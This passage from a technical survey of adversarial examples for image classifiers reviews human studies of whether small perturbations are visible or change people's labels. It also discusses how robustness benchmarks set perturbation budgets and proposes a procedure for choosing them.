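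The number of people who chose the wrong picture would distinguish these cases, but Xu and colleagues report only the total error rate. They also convert the results to a score on a bell curve. The score is negative at 4/255, but this adds no new evidence because it is negative whenever fewer than half the answers are correct. A repeat of the study could include some identical pairs, or drop the third answer so that guessing would be correct half the time.

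### Why the results differ

At 8/255, people caught over 80% of the attacks on birds, 60.8% of the cloaks on faces, and 27.4% of the attacked images in the 2026 study. The face study should have been the easiest, because only its participants saw the original beside the altered picture. Differences in study design explain much of this unexpected result.

| | Redgrave and Czajka | Xu and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
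|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 330 | 26 | 346 in six studies |
| Pictures on screen | One | Original and altered | One |
| Share altered | 40 of 50 | One in every pair | 50 of 100, plus attention checks |
| Possible answers | Perturbed or not | First, second or same | Five-point scale |
| Result if nobody sees anything | Hit rate equals false-alarm rate | Between 0% and about 33% correct | Gap of zero |

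Different chance levels alone make the first two studies hard to compare. Unsure viewers in the bird survey had to choose between two answers, and "perturbed" was usually the right one, whereas unsure viewers in the face study could say "the same" and be wrong. The instructions may have widened the difference, because the bird survey began with labelled examples of the noise and Xu and colleagues mention no such examples.

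The pictures also differed. Bird photographs often contain a lot of plain sky or water, where noise is easy to see. Xu and colleagues used high-resolution portraits, in which pixel-level noise may look finer on the screen.

Finally, two attacks with the same L∞ budget can differ in how visible their changes are. One may push nearly every pixel to the limit while another reaches it in just a few places, and one may produce fine grain while another produces blotches or stripes. Redgrave and Czajka attacked classifiers, whereas the cloaks target the inner layers of an image generator. A detection rate measured at 8/255 therefore applies to the attack and kind of picture tested, and researchers who want to use it elsewhere should first test a sample of their own pictures.

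### A person inside the search

All of these studies test pictures that an attack has already produced. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) instead involves people in the attack itself. Its method needs only a few rounds and no gradients, so it is practical to consult a person in each round.

The method uses an evolution strategy, a search that improves a group of candidates by repeated selection. In each round, the program generates a small set of altered pictures, and a person picks those that look closest to the original. The program generates the next set from a distribution shifted towards the person's choices. The only information it needs from the classifier is each picture's label. The researchers found adversarial examples for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, including some that fooled networks trained to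 resist L∞ attacks.

The method avoids the weaknesses of a computed distance because there is no formula to exploit. It does not guarantee an invisible change, though, because people only rank the candidates, and even the best one may be visibly altered. The result still needs a visibility test, preferably with people who took no part in the search.

Human time also limits the method. Even at one minute per picture, the 2,966 photographs that Fazlija and colleagues used would take about 49 hours. That rules the method out for adversarial training, but an attacker who needs only one picture can still use it. A phisher who tries several backgrounds and keeps the most convincing one already does something similar by hand.

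## Testing whether people's answers change

To test label preservation, researchers have to ask people what an altered picture shows and compare their answers with those for the original. Adversarial training omits this step and treats people's answers as fixed. In experiments, people's answers depend on how long they look, which options they are given and who they are.

### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

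In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to fool people with a method designed for networks. They pointed out that nobody could make an adversarial example for people if the definition required a model and a person to disagree. They therefore counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the unaltered picture.

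An attacker can't compute gradients through a brain, so the researchers needed perturbations that would transfer from neural networks to people. They searched for perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, because these are more likely to work on a system that wasn't used to make them. They also placed a model of the retina in front of each network. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so this layer blurred the picture more towards its edges. They based the amount of blur on the size of the screen, the viewer's distance from it and measurements of the macaque visual system. The blur stopped the attack from relying on details that a viewer would miss.

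Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns called masks, and the participant then pressed one of two buttons. The short exposure limits how far later stages of visual processing can feed back to earlier ones. It also makes people err on ordinary photographs, so that a small extra effect becomes measurable. The 38 participants saw four kinds of picture:

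- Unaltered photographs.
- Photographs perturbed towards the other class in the pair, with ε = 32 (in brightness levels out of 255). This is four times the standard budget, and people could see the change.
- Photographs with the same perturbation flipped upside down. The flip keeps the amount and texture of the noise, but the noise no longer lines up with the picture. Flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks that the researchers had kept out of the attack.
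- Photographs of something else, perturbed towards one of the two classes with ε = 40. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the buttons said "cat" and "dog".

The last condition provides the best evidence that the perturbation carries information about its target. Both answers are wrong, and degrading the image would not in itself favour either. But participants chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes.

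The perturbation also led participants to make more mistakes when the correct answer was available. Veerabadran and colleagues reported the same experiment again in 2023 and estimated that the perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped control. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence for this effect. The table shows how many people did worse on the attacked pictures.

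| Classes | Worse than on unaltered pictures | Worse than on flipped controls | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29 | 22 | 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 | 23 | 32 |

In about a third of cases, a participant did at least as well on the attacked pictures as on the flipped ones. A few pictures had a much stronger effect. Four of the six people who briefly saw one attacked picture of a spider called it a snake, though six people are too few to establish a rate.

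Elsayed and colleagues were confident that they had fooled people without changing what the pictures showed, because someone with unlimited time would generally still give the original label. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this by asking about 50 people to sort cats from dogs with no time limit. Most answers were correct, but people still made more errors on attacked pictures (13.5%) than on the controls (8.9%).

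With ε = 32, the noise may simply hide a detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog, while the flipped noise covers a less important part of the image. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the original result too. It doesn't explain the aeroplane results well, because those images had no cat or dog features to hide.

### Untimed choices between two versions of a picture

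Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with smaller perturbations (ε = 2 to ε = 16) and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and had to say which looked more like a named class. The bias in the table is the percentage of choices that went to the version the networks favoured, minus 50.

| Participants | The two versions | Example question | Bias (95% confidence interval) |
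|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat made more cat-like to the networks, and the same cat made less so | Which looks more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| 396 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored | Which looks more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
| 389 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more cat-like? (or, in other blocks, more truck-like?) | 5 to 7 points |

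Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, the perturbation might make a cat look more or less cat-like by sharpening or blurring it. The second compares two perturbations with the same statistics, but one may be easier to see on the picture. In the third, people's choices between the same two images changed with the question, so they can't have picked the noisier version every time. But the question is odd when the picture shows an omelette, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

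The bias grew with ε but was already detectable at ε = 2. In the third experiment, people chose the version the networks favoured on 52% of trials at that level. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.29, 0.26 and 0.25 in the three experiments, which psychologists would usually call large. But it compares the average bias with the variation between participants after each has made 96 choices, so a large value shows that the bias is consistent, not that the bias has much influence on any one choice.

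At ε = 2, the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.18 to 0.20, so the average bias was about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants. Each person made about 24 choices at that level, if the trials were evenly divided. Guessing alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, so an average bias of two points gives a d of about 0.2.

These experiments also tested Elsayed and colleagues' suspicion that the model of the retina was important. Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliably strong increase in the bias when they added it. The type of network mattered more. In a further experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts directly. People more often chose the self-attention version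 as closer to the target class. Those perturbations also followed the edges in the picture more closely.

### Why a biased choice is not a mistaken elephant

A network that labels an adversarially perturbed picture of an elephant "clock" has misclassified it, but a person can pick one of two versions of the picture as more clock-like without denying that it shows an elephant. Both versions contain everything that makes the elephant recognisable, so those features can't guide the choice, and even a very faint difference between the versions can affect it. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, participants made relatively few errors even at ε = 16.

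In signal detection theory, a perturbation can shift a viewer's choices between two pictures but rarely change how the viewer labels a single picture. If a perturbation raises a viewer's average impression of how clock-like a picture is by only 0.07 standard deviations, the viewer will pick the perturbed version from a pair 52% of the time. Suppose the elephant's average is five standard deviations below the viewer's threshold for calling a single picture a clock. The same perturbation then raises the chance of the answer "clock" from about 3 in 10 million to about 4 in 10 million. The five is an invented figure, but any clear photograph would give a similar result.

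The paired experiments contradict the assumption that people experience small perturbations as meaningless noise, but they are not evidence that these perturbations break label preservation. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use such perturbations to influence many people slightly, for instance by making a politician's photograph look more trustworthy. This is speculation, because they tested only object categories, and an advertiser or campaigner has much stronger ways to alter a photograph.

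### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Researchers also disagree about whether people can work out the wrong label a network has given an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments, most of them with "fooling images". These are patterns that mean little to people but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". They have no original label to preserve, so they can only test whether people's labels match the network's.

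In most of the experiments, participants guessed which label the machine had chosen. In the first, they chose between the machine's label and a random one, and 98% of them picked the machine's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify pictures.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They calculated how often people agreed with the machine instead of how many people beat chance.

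| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling image: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling image: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling image: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight patterns like television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
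| Altered digit: guess the machine's wrong answer | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a noisy patch in the corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Object with an adversarial texture: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The gap is widest with 48 labels. People guessing at random would match the machine on one picture in 48 on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of the people with exactly one. By this method, 45% of random guessers would appear to agree with the machine, since about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half the pictures.

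Counting the people who beat chance is a sensible way to test whether people and networks agree at all, and they do, but it is a poor measure of how much they agree.

The choice of wrong labels also made a large difference. Dujmović and colleagues offered one group the machine's labels for ten pictures, each alongside three random labels. Average agreement with the machine was 49.8%, where guessing would give 25%. For another group, the three alternatives fitted the picture's obvious features, and agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, one picture that a network had labelled "volcano" contained a fluorescent orange curve, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

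This second test is harsh because the researchers deliberately picked rival labels that resembled the picture. But the network chose from those same labels, along with every other ImageNet label, and was still more than 99% confident in its answer. People could apparently narrow the picture down to things that are bright and orange, but not to a volcano.

The results also depended on the choice of images. Dujmović and colleagues took five fooling images for each of ten categories and asked people which looked most like the category and which looked least like it. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar ones, although the network was equally confident about both. When the researchers made their own static-like patterns, overall agreement was at chance, and no single pattern produced agreement significantly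 above chance.

Zhou and Firestone proposed that visible noise that fools many accurate models will tend to look like its target to people. Dujmović and colleagues came close to testing this in their last experiment, which used pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the other labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the other labels suited the picture. The proposal therefore seems to hold only when people have poor alternatives to choose from.

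The two sides are closer on one important point than the titles of their papers suggest. Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be a dog. A network can't express this difference because it must return a label, and participants who have to choose a label can't express it either. The experiments mostly measure resemblance, so a company shouldn't expect its staff to predict which pictures will fool its classifier.

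### Perturbations that change most people's answers

The attacks described so far came mostly from networks without adversarial training, and they barely affected people who had time to look. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design the perturbations and got a far stronger effect.

Participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards, and chose from nine kinds of animal: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. Some perturbations were meant only to remove the original category, and others to produce a particular new one. The researchers limited the L2 norm of each perturbation to 30, on pictures of 150,528 values.

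When the perturbation came from a network trained with an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers at the full budget no longer matched the original category. For targeted perturbations, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% from guessing. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network had almost no effect. The researchers also tried blending the original with a real photograph of the target category, but within the same budget this didn't change people's answers either.

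The result barely changed when exposure times ranged from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing does not explain it. The targeted method also worked on arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, for which people chose the intended category 55% of the time.

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small. An L2 length of 30 is modest by two measures in the supplement to the conference version of their paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Random noise starts to impair people's recognition at about that length, and the median distance between two natural photographs is about 132.

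The perturbation is still large compared with the budgets in most robustness research. Spread evenly over the picture, it would change every value by about 20 brightness levels out of 255. An attack within the standard L∞ budget of 8/255 can reach an L2 length of only about 12 on a picture of this size, so the result doesn't show that people change their answers at the standard budget. It does show that a perturbation's size is a poor guide to its effect on people unless one also knows how the attacker chose it. With ε = 32, Elsayed and colleagues could change each value by more than 20 levels, yet they raised errors by only a few points.

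It is debatable whether these participants were fooled. Gaziv and colleagues describe the effect as a previously undetected weakness in human vision. But if most people call an altered picture of a dog a cat, it is just as reasonable to say that the picture now shows a cat. Elsayed and colleagues had already written that anyone who fools people with unlimited viewing time will need a better standard of truth than human labels. No such standard exists for a picture that a computer has altered until it no longer corresponds to a real scene.

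A defender doesn't have to settle this. If the threat model defines the correct label as the one people give, most of these perturbations have changed the correct label, and a classifier that still answers "dog" in those cases is wrong.

### Pictures on which people disagree

Averages over participants can hide consistent differences between them. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately made pictures that people disagree about. One of their methods uses an image generator and two digit classifiers. At each step, the program adjusts the picture to make one classifier more confident that it is, for example, a 3 and the other more confident that it is a 7. The result still resembles a digit because the generator has learned what handwriting looks like.

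The researchers recruited 400 people and excluded 154 who failed the checks on their answers. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 pictures, choosing from all ten digits. People disagreed about more than half of the pictures. For nearly 80% of the pictures, most answers were either of the two intended digits.

Each picture received only about six answers, so one dissenting vote was enough to count as disagreement, and some of those votes must have been careless. Wei and colleagues then trained a model on everyone's answers and adjusted a copy for each participant. The personal copies predicted that participant's answers to new pictures about five percentage points better than the shared model, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people. Random slips would not have been predictable in this way, so the result suggests that much of the disagreement was not carelessness.

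Wei and colleagues then used personal models of 18 new participants to make pictures meant to split particular pairs, so that one person would see a 3 and the other a 7. The share of pictures that split a pair, either as intended or with the answers swapped, was 3 percentage points higher than in the first round. Among those pictures, the share that split the pair as intended was 12 points higher. These gains are modest, but each model had only a few hundred answers to learn from.

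These pictures show that an image near the boundary between two classes may have no single human label. They were ambiguous by design, so they don't show how often people disagree about ordinary photographs, with or without an attack.

### Stating whose label counts

A threat model that relies on human labels should therefore specify the viewing time $t$, the question $q$ (including the permitted answers) and the group of observers $O$. Let $S_{t,q,O}(x)$ be the share of those observers who give picture $x$ its original label under those conditions. One workable definition is that a perturbation $\delta$ preserves the label if

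$$S_{t,q,O}(x) - S_{t,q,O}(x+\delta) \le m ,$$

where $m$ is the largest loss of agreement the defender will accept. Comparing with the unaltered picture matters because people make mistakes on those too, especially when they see them briefly.

The choice of margin can decide the result. In the untimed test with cats and dogs, 91.1% of answers were correct on the flipped controls and 86.5% on the attacked pictures. If the controls stand in for the originals, the loss of 4.6 points passes with a margin of ten points and fails with a margin of two. The loss is also an average, so it could mean that every picture lost a little agreement or that about one in twenty lost all of it. The second would be much worse for anyone who copies labels during training.

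Researchers need many answers per picture to tell these cases apart. Estimating a share near 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 people. That is too expensive for a whole training set but feasible for a sample of the strongest attacks. If people already disagree about the unaltered picture, evaluators can accept more than one answer or leave the picture out, as Fazlija and colleagues did with photographs that had several possible labels.

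As in visibility tests, the conditions should match the threat. A driver sees a road sign for longer than 63 milliseconds, and no random patterns follow it, so the masked experiments probably overstate how often such an attack would mislead drivers. A two-button test is also unsuitable because a driver who can't read a sign doesn't have to pick one of two meanings. A moderator reviewing an uploaded photograph has several seconds to answer a specific question, such as whether it breaks a rule, so participants should answer that question rather than choose from a list of animals.

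Some systems have more than one human observer. A police officer may see an altered licence plate for a moment in traffic, while a clerk can enlarge and study the camera's photograph. If only the officer misreads the plate, the perturbation has changed one human label but not the other. If the clerk makes the final decision about the ticket, the defender should use the clerk's reading to judge whether the camera's software got the plate wrong.

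## Setting the perturbation budget

Tests on people can show how much an attacker can alter an image before viewers notice the change or classify the image differently. Commonly used budgets are based more on convention than on such tests.

### Where the usual values came from

Goodfellow and colleagues chose 0.25 for handwritten digits because people could still read the perturbed digits. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST digits and 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10. They give no reason for either number in the body of their paper.

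They did explain why no budget should exceed 0.5. With that much freedom, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey picture a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but it had tested only the one-step fast gradient sign method.

Croce and colleagues later set the budgets for the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the L∞ norm for ImageNet. They took these values from earlier research, on the grounds that every image within the budget should keep its true label.

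### Budgets do not carry over

If every one of a picture's $n$ values moves by the full L∞ budget $\varepsilon$, the perturbation has an L2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

| Pictures | Number of values | L∞ budget | Largest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28, grey | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
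| ImageNet, 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with seven times the L2 length on a 224×224 colour picture as on a CIFAR-10 picture, because the larger picture is seven times as wide and as high. A fixed L2 budget therefore allows a smaller change per value on the larger picture. Spread evenly, an L2 budget of 0.5 moves each value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 2.3 levels, but each value of a 224×224 picture by a third of a level. Allowing the same average change on the larger picture would take an L2 budget of 3.5.

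No single L2 budget matches the L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 either. To keep every value within eight levels of its original, an L2 budget can be at most 0.031, far below the 1.74 in the table.

An L∞ budget needs a new test when the resolution changes, even though its numerical value stays the same. Suppose a change of at most 8/255 per pixel turns a 32×32 thumbnail of a horse into something people call a dog. If we replace every pixel in the original and altered thumbnails with a 7×7 block of the same colour, we get two 224×224 pictures that look the same as the thumbnails when displayed at the same size, and they still differ by at most 8/255. The attacker can therefore make any change to the enlarged picture that was possible on the thumbnail, and can also alter finer detail. However, a real photograph of that size contains detail that may help people recognise the horse, and only a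 new test can show which effect is larger.

### Two ceilings

A perturbation budget can be too large because observers notice the change or because they give the picture a different label. People usually notice a change at a smaller size than it takes to alter the label. At 8/255, for example, alert viewers spotted most attacks on bird photographs, though they would still label the pictures as birds.

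The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a trade-off for the attacker in choosing $\varepsilon$. A larger value fools the model more often but makes the perturbation easier for a person to detect. This trade-off matters only if detection would stop the attack. A pirate streamer can use perturbations that people notice, so the defender has to prepare for any perturbation up to the size that would change the correct label.

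Beyond the label ceiling, a defence can cause errors of its own.

### When people change their answer and the model does not

An invariance-based adversarial example is a picture altered so that people give it a new label while the model keeps the old one, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes only the model's answer. For instance, someone might alter the amount on a cheque so that a clerk reads a 5 where the machine still reads a 3. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to resist Lp-limited attacks were more vulnerable to such pictures than undefended classifiers.

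Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show why this happens. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, they define the label ceiling as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people give } x+\delta \text{ a label other than } y\},$$

leaving out pictures that people cannot label at all. Let $x_2$ be the nearest picture with a different label. Pixel norms match human vision poorly, so there will usually be another picture $x_1$ that is further away and still has the label $y$, such as a shifted copy of $x$. If the budget is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, training does not cover $x_1$ and the model may get it wrong. If the budget is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that is robust at $x$ must give $x_2$ the label $y$, which is an error. No budget rules out both mistakes.

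Only a distance that always places pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels would avoid this problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label every picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

Distances between images in a dataset can show that a budget is too large. In Goodfellow's example, an MNIST 7 and 9 are 3.21 apart in L2 distance, so the image halfway between them is about 1.6 from each. Tramèr and colleagues tested one model with an L2 budget of 2. A model that was robust at both digits with that budget would have to classify the halfway image as both a 7 and a 9.

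### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues made invariance-based examples automatically by finding the training digit of another class that came closest to the original after small rotations and shifts, then basing the perturbation on the difference between the two. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

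| Attack | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic (about 26 pixels changed on average in successful cases) | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is therefore already above the label ceiling for at least a fifth of the digits. The jump from 26% to 88% probably comes from the high contrast of MNIST digits, which are almost pure white on black. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade part of the old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new stroke at 0.4, so the two look nearly equally bright. With a budget of 0.3, the old stroke stays at 0.7 or above and the new one can't exceed 0.3, so the old digit still stands out. A program that treats everything above 0.5 as white would recover the original digit in both cases, which suggests how a model can be very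 robust and still classify images differently from people.

One model has a mathematical proof that it gives the original label to 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, it gave the original label to 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade examples. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the change.

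Tramèr and colleagues also compared models on the digits whose labels had changed. At 0.3, an undefended network's predictions matched people's new labels on 33% of these digits, and those of the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained matched on none. The sample was small, since only 21 of the 100 digits met the 70% standard. But across a whole series of networks, those trained with larger budgets matched people's labels less often. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, so a cautious budget reduces the problem without removing it. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training helped, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

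High test accuracy does not reveal the problem, as Tramèr and colleagues explain with an artificial task. In a simplified version, each input has two features. The first is either 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign alone determines the true label. The second is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the collected data. A model that uses only the second feature almost always predicts the original label on the test set, even if an attacker shifts each feature by up to 0.99. But a shift of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of the first feature, which changes the true label but not the model's prediction. Real test sets allow the same mistake when they leave out unusual inputs, as MNIST does with its neatly centred digits.

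The evidence for photographs is more scattered. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. They also cite research in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. On CIFAR-10, they cite Sharif and colleagues' finding that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people. Some researchers had nonetheless tried to train CIFAR-10 models to withstand changes of 32/255.

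### How much of the CIFAR-10 benchmark is still valid

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their label. They based this estimate on the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that fooled their best network, which had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the research team labelled these 2,629 pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 labelled them too. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions, and their accuracy was on average about 25% lower on the attacked pictures.

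The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class.

If people labelled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. If only the 727 invalid pictures count as errors, the ceiling is 92.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many networks and fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of training data. The predicted robustness levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation.

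The two estimates agree closely, but both are rough. Nobody checked the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and any that people would misread would lower the human average. People also mislabelled some unaltered thumbnails, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The attack was aimed at the network, and one designed to mislead people could lower the human figure to well below 90%. The estimates therefore apply to one network and one attack. A more robust network may yield more invalid pictures, because attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that people find meaningful.

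When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human average rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. Label changes account for about 28% of the network's apparent errors, but most of the gap between networks and people remains. The record in Bunzel's survey is less than two points above the network's original accuracy and about 15 points below the original human average. Bartoldson and colleagues also found preliminary signs that attacks during training create invalid pictures. If they do, adversarial training teaches the network some wrong labels.

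### Weighing the direction of a change

An Lp budget limits how far a picture moves but ignores where it moves to. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure called Projected Displacement, which gives a perturbation a high score if it moves a picture towards examples of other classes. For a picture $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$, the score is

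$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta) = \max_{\tilde x}\; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde x - x\|_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde x - x}{\|\tilde x - x\|_2} .$$

Here $\tilde x$ runs over training pictures with a different label from $x$. The term $\langle \delta, u\rangle$ is the distance that $\delta$ moves the picture towards $\tilde x$, and it is divided by a fraction $\beta$ of the whole distance. Muthukumar and colleagues set $\beta$ to one half, so a perturbation that goes halfway towards any such picture scores at least 1. For ImageNet they keep 50 varied pictures from each of the 1,000 classes, so each perturbation requires 49,950 comparisons.

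In an invented example, a picture has two pixels, $x=(0.2, 0.2)$, and the only training picture of another class is $\tilde x=(0.8, 0.2)$. The distance between them is 0.6, so the denominator is half that, 0.3. Raising the first pixel by 0.3 scores 1. Raising the second pixel by 0.3, or lowering the first by 0.1, scores zero because neither change brings the picture closer to $\tilde x$.

The researchers also define an exact version, which replaces the denominator with the true distance to the point where the label changes. They prove that no perturbation with an exact score of at most 1 changes the true label, so a limit of 1 never requires a model to give a wrong answer. But computing the exact score requires knowing the correct label of every possible picture, the same obstacle Tramèr and colleagues identified. The practical version estimates the exact score from training pictures, so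 it doesn't have this guarantee.

In the main test, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of ordinary image damage, at five levels of severity, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They assumed that this damage preserves the label, and used the differences between photographs of different classes as examples of changes that alter the label. Muthukumar (2025), the supplement to the conference version, lists the scores for one photograph of a lionfish. The damage in the table is at the highest severity tested.

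| Change to the lionfish | L∞ size | Projected Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Change that alters the label | 0.90 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 |

Projected Displacement clearly separates the noise from the change that alters the label, which the L∞ norm barely does. It does worse with weather and brightness changes, which score above 1. Across the 5,000 photographs, weather damage averages 1.53 even at the second-lowest severity. A limit of 1 would therefore leave a model unprotected against many foggy or snowy pictures that people can probably still label.

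The opposite error may be more serious. The test would probably count some perturbations as safe even though they make people see a cat instead of a dog. Its label-changing examples were differences between whole photographs, which are very large. Gaziv and colleagues changed most people's answers with perturbations of L2 length 30. Even if one of these points straight at a picture at the median distance of 132, it scores only $30/(0.5 \times 132) = 0.45$ for that picture. To reach 1, it would need a comparison picture within a distance of 60.

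Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six robust ImageNet models with both the L∞ size and the Projected Displacement score limited to 16/255. Adding the second limit to the L∞ limit raised the strongest model's accuracy from 25% to 32% and the weakest model's from 4% to 17%. They interpret this as a sign that the extra limit removed unsafe changes. But any extra limit on the attacker can only help the model. They also ran the ordinary attack first and shrank its perturbations afterwards, so an attack designed for the combined limit might have found more errors.

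According to the supplement, Projected Displacement also does not rank changes that all preserve the label, so it can't replace a perceptual similarity metric or measure how visible a change is. Nor is it meant to detect images unlike the training data. For now, it is best used as a second check on perturbations that an Lp budget allows, followed by a test on people.

### A procedure for choosing the budget

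1. **Choose the ceiling from the threat model.** If the attack fails once somebody notices the change, use the visibility ceiling. If viewers only need to recognise the content, use the label ceiling. If the attacker has no original picture to alter, as in phishing, a perturbation budget is the wrong tool.
2. **Estimate the ceiling from human data.** Attack a sample of the real pictures at several budgets and test people under realistic viewing conditions. For the label ceiling, include attacks on an adversarially trained network and some handmade examples, because attacks on ordinary networks rarely change people's answers. Choose the largest budget at which the data rule out an unacceptable effect.
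3. **Report accuracy over a range of budgets.** Mądry and colleagues did this for their networks and found that accuracy held up at budgets no larger than the one used in training. On MNIST it fell sharply soon after 0.3, which a single score at 0.3 would have hidden. A curve also lets readers with a different ceiling find the figure they need.
4. **Inspect attacked pictures by eye.** Those that fooled the model show how many of its apparent errors are really changed labels. Inspect some that did not fool it as well, because an invariance-based error looks like a successful defence in the robust accuracy figure.

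### A worked example

Suppose a photo-sharing site sorts uploads into categories, and some users alter prohibited pictures to get them past the classifier. The pictures have to stay recognisable, so the label ceiling applies. The site accepts a drop of at most five percentage points in how often people agree with the original label. It tests 400 pictures at each budget, collecting one answer per picture from its moderators, and separately asks which pictures look altered. All figures in this example are invented.

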